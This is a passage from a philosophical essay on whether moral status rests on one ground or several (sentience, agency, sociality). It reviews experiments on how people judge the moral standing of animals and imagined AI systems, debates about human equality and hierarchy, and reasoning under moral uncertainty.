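Dung answers that introspection is unreliable only about some things. We can rely on it to know whether we are in pain or seeing a red tomato. It goes wrong when it makes consciousness seem non-physical, but the belief that pain is bad does not imply that pain is non-physical, since something can be both physical and bad. Kammerer could respond that pain seems so important partly because it seems so unlike anything physical. Dung also appeals to judgments about cases. We give patients anaesthetics so that they will not feel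 the surgery, and we think it is bad for a conscious but paralysed patient to be unhappy, a worry that does not arise for someone in a coma. But these judgments may depend on the same impression that Kammerer distrusts. Kammerer has since published a reply to Dung.

Dung defends only the claim that consciousness is morally relevant, and leaves open whether other features are too. So even if his replies succeed, they do not show that there is a single ground. If Kammerer is right, sentientism loses its only ground, whereas a disjunctive account can still rely on agency.

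## Whether a feature counts on its own

Philosophers on every side of this dispute take a being, add or remove one feature, and ask whether its moral status changes. For example, if a Vulcan matters without having feelings, then feelings are not necessary for moral status. If a zombie does not matter despite having agency, then agency is not sufficient.

Those inferences are valid, but they do not support two further conclusions, which both assume that a feature makes the same difference wherever it occurs. The first is that feelings are not a ground at all, because the Vulcan keeps its status without them. The second is that consciousness is a ground by itself, because the zombie loses its status without it.

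### The additive fallacy

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticised this assumption in arguments about right and wrong acts. James Rachels gave a famous example. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

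The conclusion follows only if the difference between killing and letting die matters either everywhere or nowhere. That would be true if each feature of an act had a fixed weight and we judged the act by adding up the weights. This view is attractive because reasons do seem to conflict when we deliberate, but the difference matters in some cases and not in others. Suppose a murderer is chasing you. Pushing him into a pit seems no worse than leaving him there after he falls in. But if you could save yourself only if an innocent stranger died, pushing the stranger in would be much worse than leaving him there.

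Multiplication works like this too. Doubling the width of a rectangle adds nothing to its area if its length is zero.

The disjunctive and conjunctive accounts both reject the additive picture. If sentience and rational agency are each enough for moral status, gaining sentience gives moral status to a being that had neither feature, but not to a rational agent, which has it already. If both are required, gaining sentience gives moral status only to the rational agent. An argument that assumes additivity therefore cannot support either account against the other. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, notes that additivity also rules out organic unities such as Moore's.

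Brown argues that additivity matters only when the parts, like the wholes, can exist independently, but rational agency cannot exist without someone who has it. Comparing the status of whole beings is therefore clearer than asking how much value each feature contributes.

### Why ordinary adults cannot settle the matter

All the accounts agree about an ordinary adult, who has every feature in dispute. Imagining the adult without one of those features helps, but the result is easy to misread. If the disjunctive account is true, an adult who lost either sentience or rational agency would still have moral value because of the other, but this wouldn't show that the lost feature doesn't count on its own. Similarly, if two lamps are each bright enough to read by, you can still read after switching off either one, but that doesn't mean neither lamp was useful.

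The beings we know best rarely have one feature without the other. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, asked 161 students to rate 22 humans and animals on how well they could think and how much they could feel. Most of the humans scored high on both, though a child and a person with a severe mental disability scored lower on thinking. Across all the ratings, the correlation between thinking and feeling was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who learn about moral value from beings like these have little chance to find out which feature it depends on.

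### A test with two features

To separate the accounts, we need four beings: one with neither feature, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. We score moral status as 1 if a being has it and 0 if it does not. Simple addition needs an intermediate score, so for that column we assume that status comes in degrees and each feature contributes half.

| The being has | Sentience or agency | Sentience and agency | Sentience alone counts | Simple addition |
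|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentience only | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Rational agency only | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Interaction** | **−1** | **+1** | **0** | **0** |

The interaction measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other. It equals the score for both features, minus the score for each feature alone, plus the score for neither. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the disjunctive account and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the conjunctive account.

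A single-ground account and simple addition both produce an interaction of zero, so we have to look at the scores for one feature alone to tell them apart. A positive interaction does not show whether both features are grounds or one is only an enabling condition.

The result also depends on which features are tested. Suppose someone thinks that mice and Vulcans have moral status but that zombies and the filter feeder do not. Among conscious beings, the interaction between feelings and agency is −1, because either is enough for moral status. Among beings without feelings, the interaction between consciousness and agency is +1, because only the Vulcan has both. This person holds a disjunctive account with consciousness as an added requirement, and a test of only one pair would miss either the disjunction or the requirement.

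Graded scores are harder to interpret because an upper limit on status can make the interaction negative even when neither feature alone gives full status. For example, if each feature is worth 0.8 but status cannot rise above 1, the interaction is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.6.

### What surveys find about experience and agency

Psychologists who study these judgments usually contrast "experience", the capacity to feel, with "agency", the capacity to think, plan and control oneself. Experience is close to sentience. Agency in this sense requires less than rational agency, because a being can plan without reflecting on its reasons.

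The contrast became standard after *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) surveyed 2,040 people online. Respondents judged characters, including an infant, a five-year-old girl and an adult, on 18 mental capacities. The researchers averaged the answers for each character and looked for capacities that rose and fell together. Two dimensions explained 97% of the variation. One of them, experience, covered hunger and ten other capacities and explained 88% alone.

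Kurt Gray told the Harvard Gazette in *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) that people attribute moral worth to beings they think have experience, and responsibility to those they think have agency. Gray and Wegner add in *Moral typecasting* (2009) that people often see a child as more vulnerable and sensitive to harm than an adult, although the child has less agency. This suggests that people don't think a being needs agency to deserve protection. But the survey compared characters that differed in many ways at once, so it could not show the effect of changing only one feature.

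Researchers also dispute the number of dimensions. Later studies found three, resembling body, heart and mind. *A question of perspective* (Bögemann, Harris and Nestler, 2025) reconciles the two results by separating differences among the beings judged from differences among the people judging them.

Experience also matters most in newer surveys. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, questioned 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, perceived sentience was the mental capacity most strongly related to moral standing. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that, in a comparison of 14 AI systems with other entities, experience had more than twice the effect of agency on whether people thought an entity could be wronged. Both features had stronger effects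 for AI systems than for the other entities, which is an interaction between each feature and the kind of entity, not between experience and agency.

These surveys are evidence that people consider some of the features more important than others, but they do not show that agency does not matter, or that it matters only in beings that can feel.

### Experiments that change one feature

Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, concluded from a series of experiments that people judge moral standing by two independent cues, the capacity for pleasure and pain and the complexity of a being's thought and way of life. Participants thought it more wrong to harm more intelligent extraterrestrials. Work summarised in *Animal Images Database* found a similar pattern for animals. When researchers varied thinking and feeling separately, each made people more likely to say that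 an animal deserved moral consideration.

This resembles the disjunctive account, but two independent cues might each add to a being's standing without either being enough for it. An experiment that varies both features can show whether the effect of one depends on the other, but only if the researchers test for that interaction.

In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues described pairs of alien species that differed in only one respect, such as how finely they could tell colours apart, and asked participants which group to save from a fire. In the first experiment, with 50 people, the researchers changed the size of one group after each answer to find how many aliens without the feature would balance ten with it. The average reached 14.4 for richer visual awareness but only 11.6 for self-awareness, which the researchers tested partly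 by whether the aliens recognised themselves in a mirror. Each sequence of adjustments had only ten participants, so the numbers had probably not settled.

Self-awareness raised ratings of consciousness more than any other feature, so people were not simply saving whoever seemed most conscious. But because the rest of each description stayed the same, the design cannot show whether self-awareness would matter more or matter less in a different kind of alien.

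A feature can also matter differently for different wrongs, which a single score for moral status would hide. In another study by Myers and colleagues, 149 people compared painless killing with torture that the victim survives. They rated torture as worse for animals and killing as worse for humans. The follow-up with students only partly repeated this result. The students rated torture as worse for both groups, but by a smaller margin for humans. Among the humans, torture was most clearly rated as worse for those who seemed to have the least agency.

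### Dangerous animals and friendly machines

Some influences on people's judgments are poor candidates for grounds of moral status. *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) found in four studies that people gave less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, whatever the animals' intelligence or capacity to suffer. It argues that harmfulness is at least as important to people's judgments as those two features. People gave harmful animals lower standing mainly out of concern for human welfare. Yet a dangerous animal can suffer as much as a harmless one, and the need to keep away from it is no reason to think its suffering matters less.

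Harmfulness can also change what people believe about a being's mind. Across the six studies in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, people gave harmful agents less moral standing, partly because they saw them as having less agency. In seven experiments with 2,499 participants, summarised by Lewis (2026) in *Getting Philosophical*, Emily Stonehouse and Ori Friedman found that people more often said an artificial agent belonged to its inventor if it had caused harm than if it had done good. These answers did not closely match participants' views about rights over the agent.

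Friendliness has a large effect in the opposite direction. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 Americans pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which it would be more wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices. The descriptions covered seven of eleven features, which the researchers varied at random.

People were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a being that acted on moral judgments to a great extent than one that did not act on them at all. The increase was 22 points for expressing emotions, 18 each for recognising emotions and cooperating with humans, 16 for having a human-like body rather than no body, and 11 for autonomy, meaning independence from human control.

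Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and so feel the most moral concern for machines that seem well disposed towards us. This gives some support to Yuan's potential-friend criterion as a description of how people think. It gives less support to sociality as a ground for moral value, because a being capable of friendship can still be hostile to humans.

These percentages are averages over many combinations of the other features, and averages hide the difference between "or" and "and". Suppose the four beings in the table are equally common. On the disjunctive account, sentience raises a being's score by 1 if it lacks agency and by 0 if it has agency, an average of one half. On the conjunctive account, sentience raises the score by 0 if the being lacks agency and by 1 if it has agency, which also averages one half. Simple addition gives the same average. Because the features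 varied at random, the design could reveal interactions, but the average effect of each feature does not show them.

When a person judges which of two harms is worse, their choice does not show whether they think either being has moral status. Someone who thinks nobody can wrong a machine could still choose harm to the machine that seems more human.

### An experiment with all four combinations

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) came closest to running the two-feature test in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. American adults each read about one version of Corion, an imaginary artificial assistant described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The autonomous version could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and the sentient version had senses, moods and pleasures. Participants then rated statements on a seven-point scale, including "Robots/AIs deserve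 to be treated with respect" and others about whether fairness applies to AIs.

In the larger of the two experiments, with 1,451 participants, either feature alone increased moral concern, and having both did not increase it significantly further. This disjunctive pattern appeared as a negative interaction on both the respect and fairness scales, but the interaction was small, explaining about 1% of the variation that the main effects left over.

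The smaller experiment, with 741 participants, found a significant interaction for fairness but not for respect. On the respect scale, the version with both features scored higher than the version with autonomy alone, but not higher than the version with sentience alone. The evidence that autonomy alone counts as much as both features together is therefore weaker than the evidence that sentience alone does.

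The questions were also about AIs in general, not Corion. Reading about one autonomous machine might persuade people that some AIs deserve respect without persuading them that every autonomous machine does. The two features may also have been enough to raise people's concern to the highest level they were willing to express about AIs, as in the example with an upper limit.

Another difficulty is that people infer features nobody has mentioned. In an earlier experiment with 254 participants, Pauketat and colleagues described only Corion's autonomy or lack of it. The autonomous version scored 1.3 standard deviations higher on perceived sentience. When they described only its sentience or lack of it to another 256 people, the sentient version scored 1.6 standard deviations higher on perceived autonomy. The later experiments greatly reduced this problem by stating whether Corion had each feature,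 but people still saw the supposedly unfeeling machine as a little more sentient when it was autonomous. Philosophers who imagine a Vulcan may make the same mistake.

Each participant read about only one version of Corion, so the results are averages across different people, which could completely hide an interaction. If half of the participants accepted the disjunctive account and half the conjunctive one, the average scores would be 0, ½, ½ and 1. The interaction would be zero, although nobody was adding the features together. A better experiment would ask each person about all four beings, including which features they thought each had and whether harming it would wrong it.

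### What people's judgments can establish

If such an experiment found a strong disjunctive pattern, it would show that most people think either feature is enough, but most people could be wrong. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes how researchers use such data to support, undermine or revise philosophical theories. Mogensen and Chalmers both rely on intuitions about unfamiliar beings. Those intuitions would be weaker evidence if few other people shared them.

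The causes of a judgment can also affect how far we should trust it. Sytsma and Machery think the two cues help explain why one philosophical tradition emphasises feeling and another emphasises thought. The experiments fit two interpretations of this difference. A defender of several grounds can say each tradition has noticed something real and ignored the rest, while a sceptic can say both have turned a habit of human psychology into a theory.

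Species membership raises the same issue. *Humans first* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants, in which most people put humans before animals even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) treats species membership as apparently irrelevant to morality and considers whether its influence discredits common intuitions about moral status. An experiment can show that species influences people's judgments, but concluding that it distorts them also requires the moral premise that species does not matter. A philosopher who thinks that being human is a ground will reject that premise.

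Even a cue that everyone accepts as relevant may be only a sign of something else that matters, rather than a ground of moral value itself. People may care more about an intelligent animal because they think intelligence matters in itself, or because they expect an intelligent animal to suffer more. Veit and Browning accept only the second reason, and their view is consistent with every experiment in which intelligence increased concern. To test it, an experiment would have to vary the animal's intelligence while participants believed its capacity for suffering stayed the same.

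## Whether several grounds would rank people unequally

Most people believe that all adults have the same moral status, however clever or charming they are. A disjunctive account could seem to threaten this belief, because if sentience, sociality and rational agency all count, a person with more of them might count for more. The commenter "hen", who denied in 2013 that it is safer to err towards the disjunctive account, had this worry.

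hen granted that people who followed Bensinger's rule would be less likely to exclude beings that ought to count. But they would be more likely to distribute moral worth unevenly among the beings they included. Both mistakes have done enormous harm. hen gave the Holocaust as an example of exclusion and feudalism as an example of uneven distribution, and did not think that one kind of mistake was necessarily worse than the other.

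### The floor and the stairway

hen thought that people want a simple criterion of moral status because they want to defend the modern conviction that moral hierarchy is always wrong. If all that matters is being human, or relevantly like a human, then we owe every human the consideration that we think others owe us. hen called this a flat moral floor, and supposed that most vegetarians have one too, at sentience. Bensinger had replaced the floor with a stairway, which let him say that chickens matter without treating them as full persons.

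But recognizing several grounds for moral worth can also rank people unequally. One argument is that once worth no longer depends on humanity alone, a society might distribute it by intelligence, strength, wealth or beauty. Aristotle reasoned in a similar way about natural slaves. He held that slavery was the best they could manage with their capacities, though he did not say that they counted for nothing.

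hen's own proposal also came from Aristotle, who noticed that some words have one central meaning and others that depend on it. A person is healthy in the central sense, while a diet is healthy because it keeps people healthy. Similarly, hen suggested, every human or relevantly human-like being might have moral value proper, and other things might have lesser forms of value that depend on their relation to that core.

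This proposal would protect equality among humans, but animals would have no moral status. Their value would not be intrinsic, so a dog would matter only because of its relation to something else. The proposal also needs an account of what makes a being relevantly human-like. If the answer is a capacity that comes in degrees, people would again be ranked by how much of it they have.

### Ann, Ben and the dog

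The objection conflates how the grounds combine with whether status comes in degrees. Bensinger favoured both a disjunctive account and a graded view, so the objection was fair to him, but a person can hold either without the other.

Suppose we could score beings from 0 to 1 for sentience, sociality and rational agency, in that order. Ann is a sociable and thoughtful adult. Ben is an adult who finds both relationships and reflection difficult. The third being is a dog. All three are fully sentient. The scores are invented, but they show how much the ranking depends on the rule for combining them.

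| Rule | Ann (1, 0.9, 0.9) | Ben (1, 0.3, 0.4) | Dog (1, 0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Take the highest score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the lowest score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Require every score to pass 0.25 | In | In | Out |
| Require every score to pass 0.35 | In | Out | Out |
| Require any one score to pass 0.35 | In | In | In |

Adding the scores gives the feared result. Ann ranks far above Ben, who ranks barely above the dog. If Ben became more withdrawn and his sociality score fell to 0.1, the dog would outrank him.

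Taking the highest score is the natural graded version of "or", because one strong feature is enough. It makes Ann and Ben equal, but it also makes the dog their equal, and sociality and agency then add nothing to the status of a fully sentient being. It still doesn't make everyone equal, because Artemis, the agent without feelings, would rank slightly below the dog if her best score were 0.9 for agency.

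Taking the lowest score is the natural graded version of "and", because a being's weakest feature limits its status. This rule separates Ann, Ben and the dog the most. It gives Ann three times Ben's status and nine times the dog's, whereas adding the scores gives her less than twice the status of either. Learning to reflect more carefully would not raise Ben's status, because his sociality would still keep it at 0.3.

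A threshold removes the ranking among those who pass it. If every score must pass 0.25, Ann and Ben are equals, but the dog lacks the status they share. If the rule is about moral status in general, this means nobody can wrong the dog. Raising the threshold to 0.35 takes away Ben's status too, although nothing about him has changed. If any one score is enough, Ben keeps his status at either threshold, but the dog is again his equal.

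Ann ranks above Ben because the account uses grades, not because it is disjunctive. A conjunctive account with grades can put larger differences between people than a disjunctive one does, and a disjunctive account with a threshold need not rank them at all.

### Whether a second ground adds anything

The disjunctive account has one difficulty of its own here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two features are each enough for the same status, it seems to matter whether a being has one or both. One may ask why the second feature earns nothing more. Conjunctive accounts avoid this question because everyone who qualifies has all the required features.

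Sometimes a second qualification adds nothing. A person entitled to citizenship by both birthplace and parentage still gets only one vote. But we know why states give each citizen one vote, whereas a defender of the disjunctive account has to explain why moral status should work the same way.

One explanation is the pluralist's point that sentience and agency support different duties. Someone with less agency might have a weaker claim to decide for himself without his pain mattering any less. For example, the Encyclopedia notes that people usually credit a seven-year-old with full moral status and still think it permissible to make some decisions for her.

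This explanation works for duties not to cause pain. It is less helpful for duties not to kill, where most people want Ann and Ben to have equally strong protection and the dog to have less. If agency explains why Ann and Ben have more protection than the dog, we need to know why Ann's greater agency does not give her more protection than Ben.

### Arneson's challenge

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls this the Singer Problem, after Peter Singer. Many people think humans have a higher status than other animals because of their superior mental capacities. But those capacities also vary among humans. The problem is to find a principle that uses these capacities to rank humans above other animals without also ranking humans against one another.

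Suppose someone thinks height determines moral status and grants full moral status to everyone over six feet. This is coherent, but if taller is better, someone who is six foot six should presumably rank above someone who only just qualifies. Arneson thinks theories based on rational agency face the same question of whether people further above the threshold rank higher.

Making the boundary of personhood vague does not explain why large differences among beings that are clearly persons should not affect their status. A wide grey area between beings that are clearly not persons and beings that clearly are would only make the boundary less abrupt, so that no tiny difference matters enormously.

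A better solution would rely on a capacity that a being either has or lacks. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are beings with second-order volitions, meaning that they want to act on some of their desires and not on others. Arneson imagines a kind of deer that, when in heat, is briefly revolted by its ordinary desire to graze and briefly wills it to stop. The deer has a second-order volition, but it is hard to believe that this makes it a person.

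The capacity to set goals seems more important, and Kantians might say that nobody has less of it just because her goals are simple. Arneson replies by imagining a creature that sets a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is to eat lunch. If the capacity is all-or-nothing, this creature has it as fully as anyone. But we value persons for their ability to choose sensibly among complicated alternatives, which people have to different degrees.

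Looking beyond the intellect to sympathy, friendliness and love would not help either. Arneson observes that someone who compares badly with Einstein in intelligence may compare just as badly with Mother Teresa in kindness, so adding sociality to agency gives people a second way to be unequal. Even a list of all-or-nothing capacities could produce a hierarchy if the highest status required all of them, though Arneson thinks this hierarchy might be manageable.

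### Range properties

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a property can come in degrees and still support equality. Some points inside a circle are nearer to the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. Rawls called being inside the circle a "range property". He thought people have equal basic rights if they have enough of two capacities, for a conception of the good and for a sense of justice.

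This shows that equality and variation are compatible, but we also need a reason to care whether someone is in the range and not where in it they fall. A village just inside Scotland is as subject to Scots law as Edinburgh is, and the reason is clear, since a legal system needs a definite territory. Arneson objects that Rawls neither gives a similar reason for ignoring differences in people's sense of justice nor says where the threshold lies.

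Jeremy Waldron has tried to develop Rawls's idea. The University of Edinburgh's *Looking for a range property*, an abstract of one of his lectures, compares Rawls's basis for equality with Kant's, which was our moral capacities, and Hobbes's, which was our vulnerability to one another. Hobbes's choice is interesting because Ann's greater sociability and intelligence do not make her any less vulnerable to attack. But a dog is also vulnerable, so if vulnerability were enough by itself, it would not set humans apart from animals.

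In *One Another's Equals*, Waldron (2017) denies that equality has a single basis and relies on four capacities: reason, autonomy, moral agency and the ability to love. It is not obvious whether a person needs all four. VoegelinView's review of the book quotes Waldron's suggestion that they form "a cluster of related capacities, complementing one another, interacting with one another", which the reviewer found evasive.

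A cluster account could be more flexible than either "or" or "and", since strength in one capacity might make up for weakness in another. Ben might qualify because he is loving, even if he reasons poorly. But we would then have to decide which combinations are enough, which resembles adding up scores and setting a pass mark. Ann and Ben would be equals if they both passed, but the account doesn't specify where the mark should be.

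### McMahan's two tiers

Another way to keep Ann and Ben equal without making the dog their equal is to set one standard for having some moral status and a higher one for having full moral status. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, restates and reconsiders a view of this kind from his book *The Ethics of Killing*.

The view sorts beings into two tiers, separated by a "threshold of respect" based on psychological capacities. Below the threshold, how wrong it is to kill a being depends on the strength of its interest in staying alive. Above it, everyone has equal worth, and killing one innocent person is as wrong as killing another. If the threshold were 0.35 for agency, Ann and Ben would both be above it and the dog would have a lesser status. This fits a disjunctive account on which sentience is enough for some moral status and rational agency is enough for more.

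McMahan lists seven challenges to this view and considers them all powerful. Several resemble Arneson's. For example, each of us began life below the threshold and developed gradually, so it is hard to believe that we suddenly became everyone's equal.

Other challenges concern the harm that death does. It is worse to break someone's leg than their toe, and worse to make someone unconscious for a year than for a day. In each case the greater harm is the greater wrong. Death usually harms a person of twenty far more than a person of ninety, but on the two-tiered view this difference does not affect how wrong it is to kill them. These challenges would remain even if everyone had identical capacities, so they are not objections to having several grounds.

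To make the change less abrupt, McMahan considers adding a middle tier. Beings in it would have some protection against being sacrificed for the greater good, and this protection would grow with their capacities until it almost matched that of full persons. A child would then approach equality gradually. But a puzzle remains at the upper threshold. It seems wrong to sacrifice a person just above it to save beings just below it, however many there are, since everyone above has the strongest protection. It also seems strange to forbid this absolutely when the beings on either side are nearly identical.

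McMahan could remove both thresholds and let protection rise with capacity at every level, but he finds that view deeply counterintuitive. He also thinks that even if it were true, people would almost certainly abuse it to justify the unjustifiable. This supports the fear that societies will misuse moral hierarchies. McMahan nevertheless ends without a secure defence of equality, and says this conclusion makes him profoundly uncomfortable.

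### Kagan's defence of hierarchy

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan is more willing to accept degrees of moral status. He argues that the features underlying moral status come in degrees, and that beings with more of those features should count for more unless something prevents it. He concludes that people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish. He insists that this does not excuse our present treatment of animals, which he calls a moral horror.

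The argument also implies that ordinary adults differ slightly in status, because their capacities differ. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He is fairly content to reply that the differences between adults are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, and that we can ignore them in practice. He knows that many readers will want more, so he offers a second reply.

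The second reply rests on the view that the correct moral rules are those that would work best for agents with our actual limits of knowledge and motivation. We are bad at measuring minds, and the more levels of status there are, the more often we will put someone on the wrong one. Kagan therefore expects the best rules to include about half a dozen levels at most, with a single level for all normal adults. We would usually assign animals to levels by species, with exceptions in extraordinary cases, such as a golden retriever that became able to write poetry.

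On this theory Ann and Ben really are equals, since the best rules determine what status people have. But their equality depends partly on our being poor judges of one another. If we could measure agency accurately and without prejudice, this reason for ranking them equally would be weaker. Arneson considers a related proposal, that equality is only a useful guide for people who cannot reliably tell who deserves more. He doubts that this is all most people mean by equality. Ben would probably say that he is Ann's equal even if everyone knew exactly how their capacities compared.

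The rival view, which Kagan calls unitarianism, is that everyone with moral status has the same status. It avoids ranking Ann above Ben, but it can still favour some people over others in practice. Singer gives equal weight to equal interests, so if a rat's toothache were slightly worse than a child's, he would relieve the rat's. He can still usually favour humans, because their interests are richer. Arneson observes that a creative genius may also have richer interests than an average person. Allegri (2021) argues in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* that the two approaches differ less in practice than they appear to. Sebo accepts nearly all of Kagan's individual arguments but rejects his conclusions, because he disagrees with Kagan's method.

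### Rights by species or by sentience

Law needs workable categories even if philosophers never agree on a theory. In *More Equal than Others* (2024), Raffael Fasel proposes giving basic legal rights to whole species. All humans would keep equal rights, whatever their individual capacities, and other species could gain rights too. According to Cochrane's *In defence of sentient rights* (2026), Fasel would choose species based on whether their members typically have the relevant capacities and whether granting them rights is politically feasible, and great apes do well on both criteria.

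Fasel thinks basing rights on individual capacities leads to what Cochrane calls "rights feudalism", in which those with greater capacities have weightier rights. He argues that sentience has this problem too, because some beings have more elaborate and intense experiences than others. A gorilla, for example, probably has a richer mental life than a goldfish.

Cochrane answers that experiences vary but the capacity to have them does not. Fasel compares sentience to a light with a dimmer switch, and Cochrane replies that a light is either on or off, however dim it is. In his view, a being has equal worth because it has a point of view from which its life can go well or badly. A drowsy or slow-witted person has such a point of view as fully as a genius does.

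In *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, Valadez criticises an earlier version of Cochrane's theory. Cochrane had objected that moral agency varies too much among humans to support equal worth, and Valadez argues that sentience likewise varies too much among animals. In one experiment, a dolphin named Natua had to tell high sounds from low ones. When they became hard to distinguish, he pressed a button to skip to the next trial, apparently because he knew he was unsure. Chimpanzees can suffer lasting psychological trauma, which toads and crickets probably cannot.

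These examples show that sentient animals need different things, which Cochrane accepts. They do not refute his claim that each of them either has a point of view or lacks one. But that claim commits him to saying that a goldfish, if it is sentient, has the same basic worth as Ann and Ben. Arneson's lunch-loving creature helps show the problem. If the barest capacity to set goals is too little to make a being our equal, it is unclear why the barest capacity to feel should be enough.

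Valadez prefers levels of moral status that depend on vulnerability and developmental needs rather than worth. Applied to people, this might give Ben stronger claims to help than Ann, the reverse of the feared ranking. But this may not be a hierarchy of status, since we can have a stronger reason to help one of two equals because he needs it more.

Cochrane's objections to Fasel are more persuasive. Cochrane thinks species membership is a biological classification that has no more moral importance in itself than having green eyes. The feasibility test also favours animals that people already like. Chimpanzees and elephants would gain rights early, while chickens and pigs, which suffer on a far larger scale in industrial farming, would have to wait. Fasel replies that he is offering a practical way forward and only wants to make the law less arbitrary. Cochrane fears that the reform would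 entrench the idea that species is what matters.

Cochrane argues that even if sentience comes in degrees, it is easier to set a threshold for one capacity than for the many that make up moral personhood. This counts against any account with several grounds, because each ground needs its own threshold. But a badly placed threshold does less harm to people when the grounds are alternatives. If the threshold for sociality rises from 0.25 to 0.35, Ben loses his status on the conjunctive account but keeps it on the disjunctive account, because he is still sentient.

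## Deciding when unsure which account is right

People have to decide how to treat animals before philosophers agree about moral status. Suppose Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong if chickens were persons, but she does not know whether they are. Her doubt may be factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which features make a being a person. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that she should treat both kinds of doubt alike. Otherwise she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which would be bizarre.

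MacAskill and colleagues argue that we can assign probabilities to moral claims even though moral truths are not a matter of chance, because we can do the same with mathematical claims. The thousandth decimal digit of pi either is a 7 or is not, but someone who has not worked it out should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

### Expected choiceworthiness

An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Moral theories differ on how choiceworthy an option is, and a person may have some credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each theory. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, she multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest total, provided that the theories' scales of choiceworthiness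 are comparable.

In one of their examples, Susan has medicine that could help a human and a chimpanzee. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it does not matter at all. Giving everything to the human is extremely wrong if the chimpanzee's welfare matters, and giving everything to the chimpanzee is extremely wrong if it does not. Splitting the medicine is slightly wrong either way. If an extreme wrong scores −100 and a slight wrong −10, giving everything to either one has an expected score of −50, while splitting has −10. Susan should therefore split the medicine, even though she is certain that this is slightly wrong.

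A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. Under this rule, Susan would never split the medicine, and the result also depends on how theories are counted. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in the disjunctive account, 0.3 in the conjunctive account and 0.2 in sentience as the only ground. She would follow the disjunctive account. Then she notices that this account has two versions, one of which requires consciousness as an enabling condition, and gives each version 0.25. The conjunctive account now seems most likely to her, so a conscious animal could lose her protection although she has learned nothing about it. MacAskill and colleagues make the same objection using two versions of utilitarianism. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem because both versions have the same implications for a conscious animal, and their credences still add up to 0.5.

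### An animal with uncertain features

Suppose an animal is sentient with probability 0.7, social in the relevant way with probability 0.2 and a rational agent with probability 0.05. Suppose also that these features are independent, so that having one makes the others no more or less likely. On the disjunctive account, the animal lacks moral status only if it lacks all three features. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.228, so the probability that it has moral status is 0.772. On the conjunctive account, it needs all three features, so the probability that it has moral status is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.007.

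The features are probably not independent. For example, an animal that cannot feel anything may be unable to care about others. But we can still work out the limits:

- **Disjunctive account:** the probability is at least 0.7, because sentience alone is that likely. It is at most 0.95, the sum of the three probabilities, which it reaches if no two features ever occur together.
- **Conjunctive account:** the probability is at most 0.05, because the animal cannot have all three features more often than it has the rarest one. It could be as low as 0.

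The person with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can now combine the accounts, here assuming independence.

| Account | Credence in the account | Probability of moral status if the account is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.386 |
| Conjunctive | 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Sentience alone | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.140 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **0.528** |

She should think it about 53% likely that the animal has moral status. If the features aren't independent, the probability could be anywhere from 49% to about 62%. For this animal, which account is true matters much more than how the features are correlated.

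Someone might be sure that there is only one ground but have no idea which of the three it is. She gives each single-ground account a credence of one third, so her probability that the animal has moral status is (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.05) ÷ 3, or about 0.32. Although she rejects the disjunctive account, she shares some of its supporters' caution, since she cannot dismiss an animal just because it lacks two of the features. If she knew that a being had exactly one of the features, she would give it a one-third chance of having moral status, whichever feature it was.

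Uncertainty can also make people less protective. A convinced sentientist would give this animal a 0.7 probability of moral status, but only 0.32 after coming to doubt which of the three features grounds it. The same doubt would make the sentientist more protective of a Vulcan, whose probability of moral status would rise from zero to at least one in three.

### Adding the stakes

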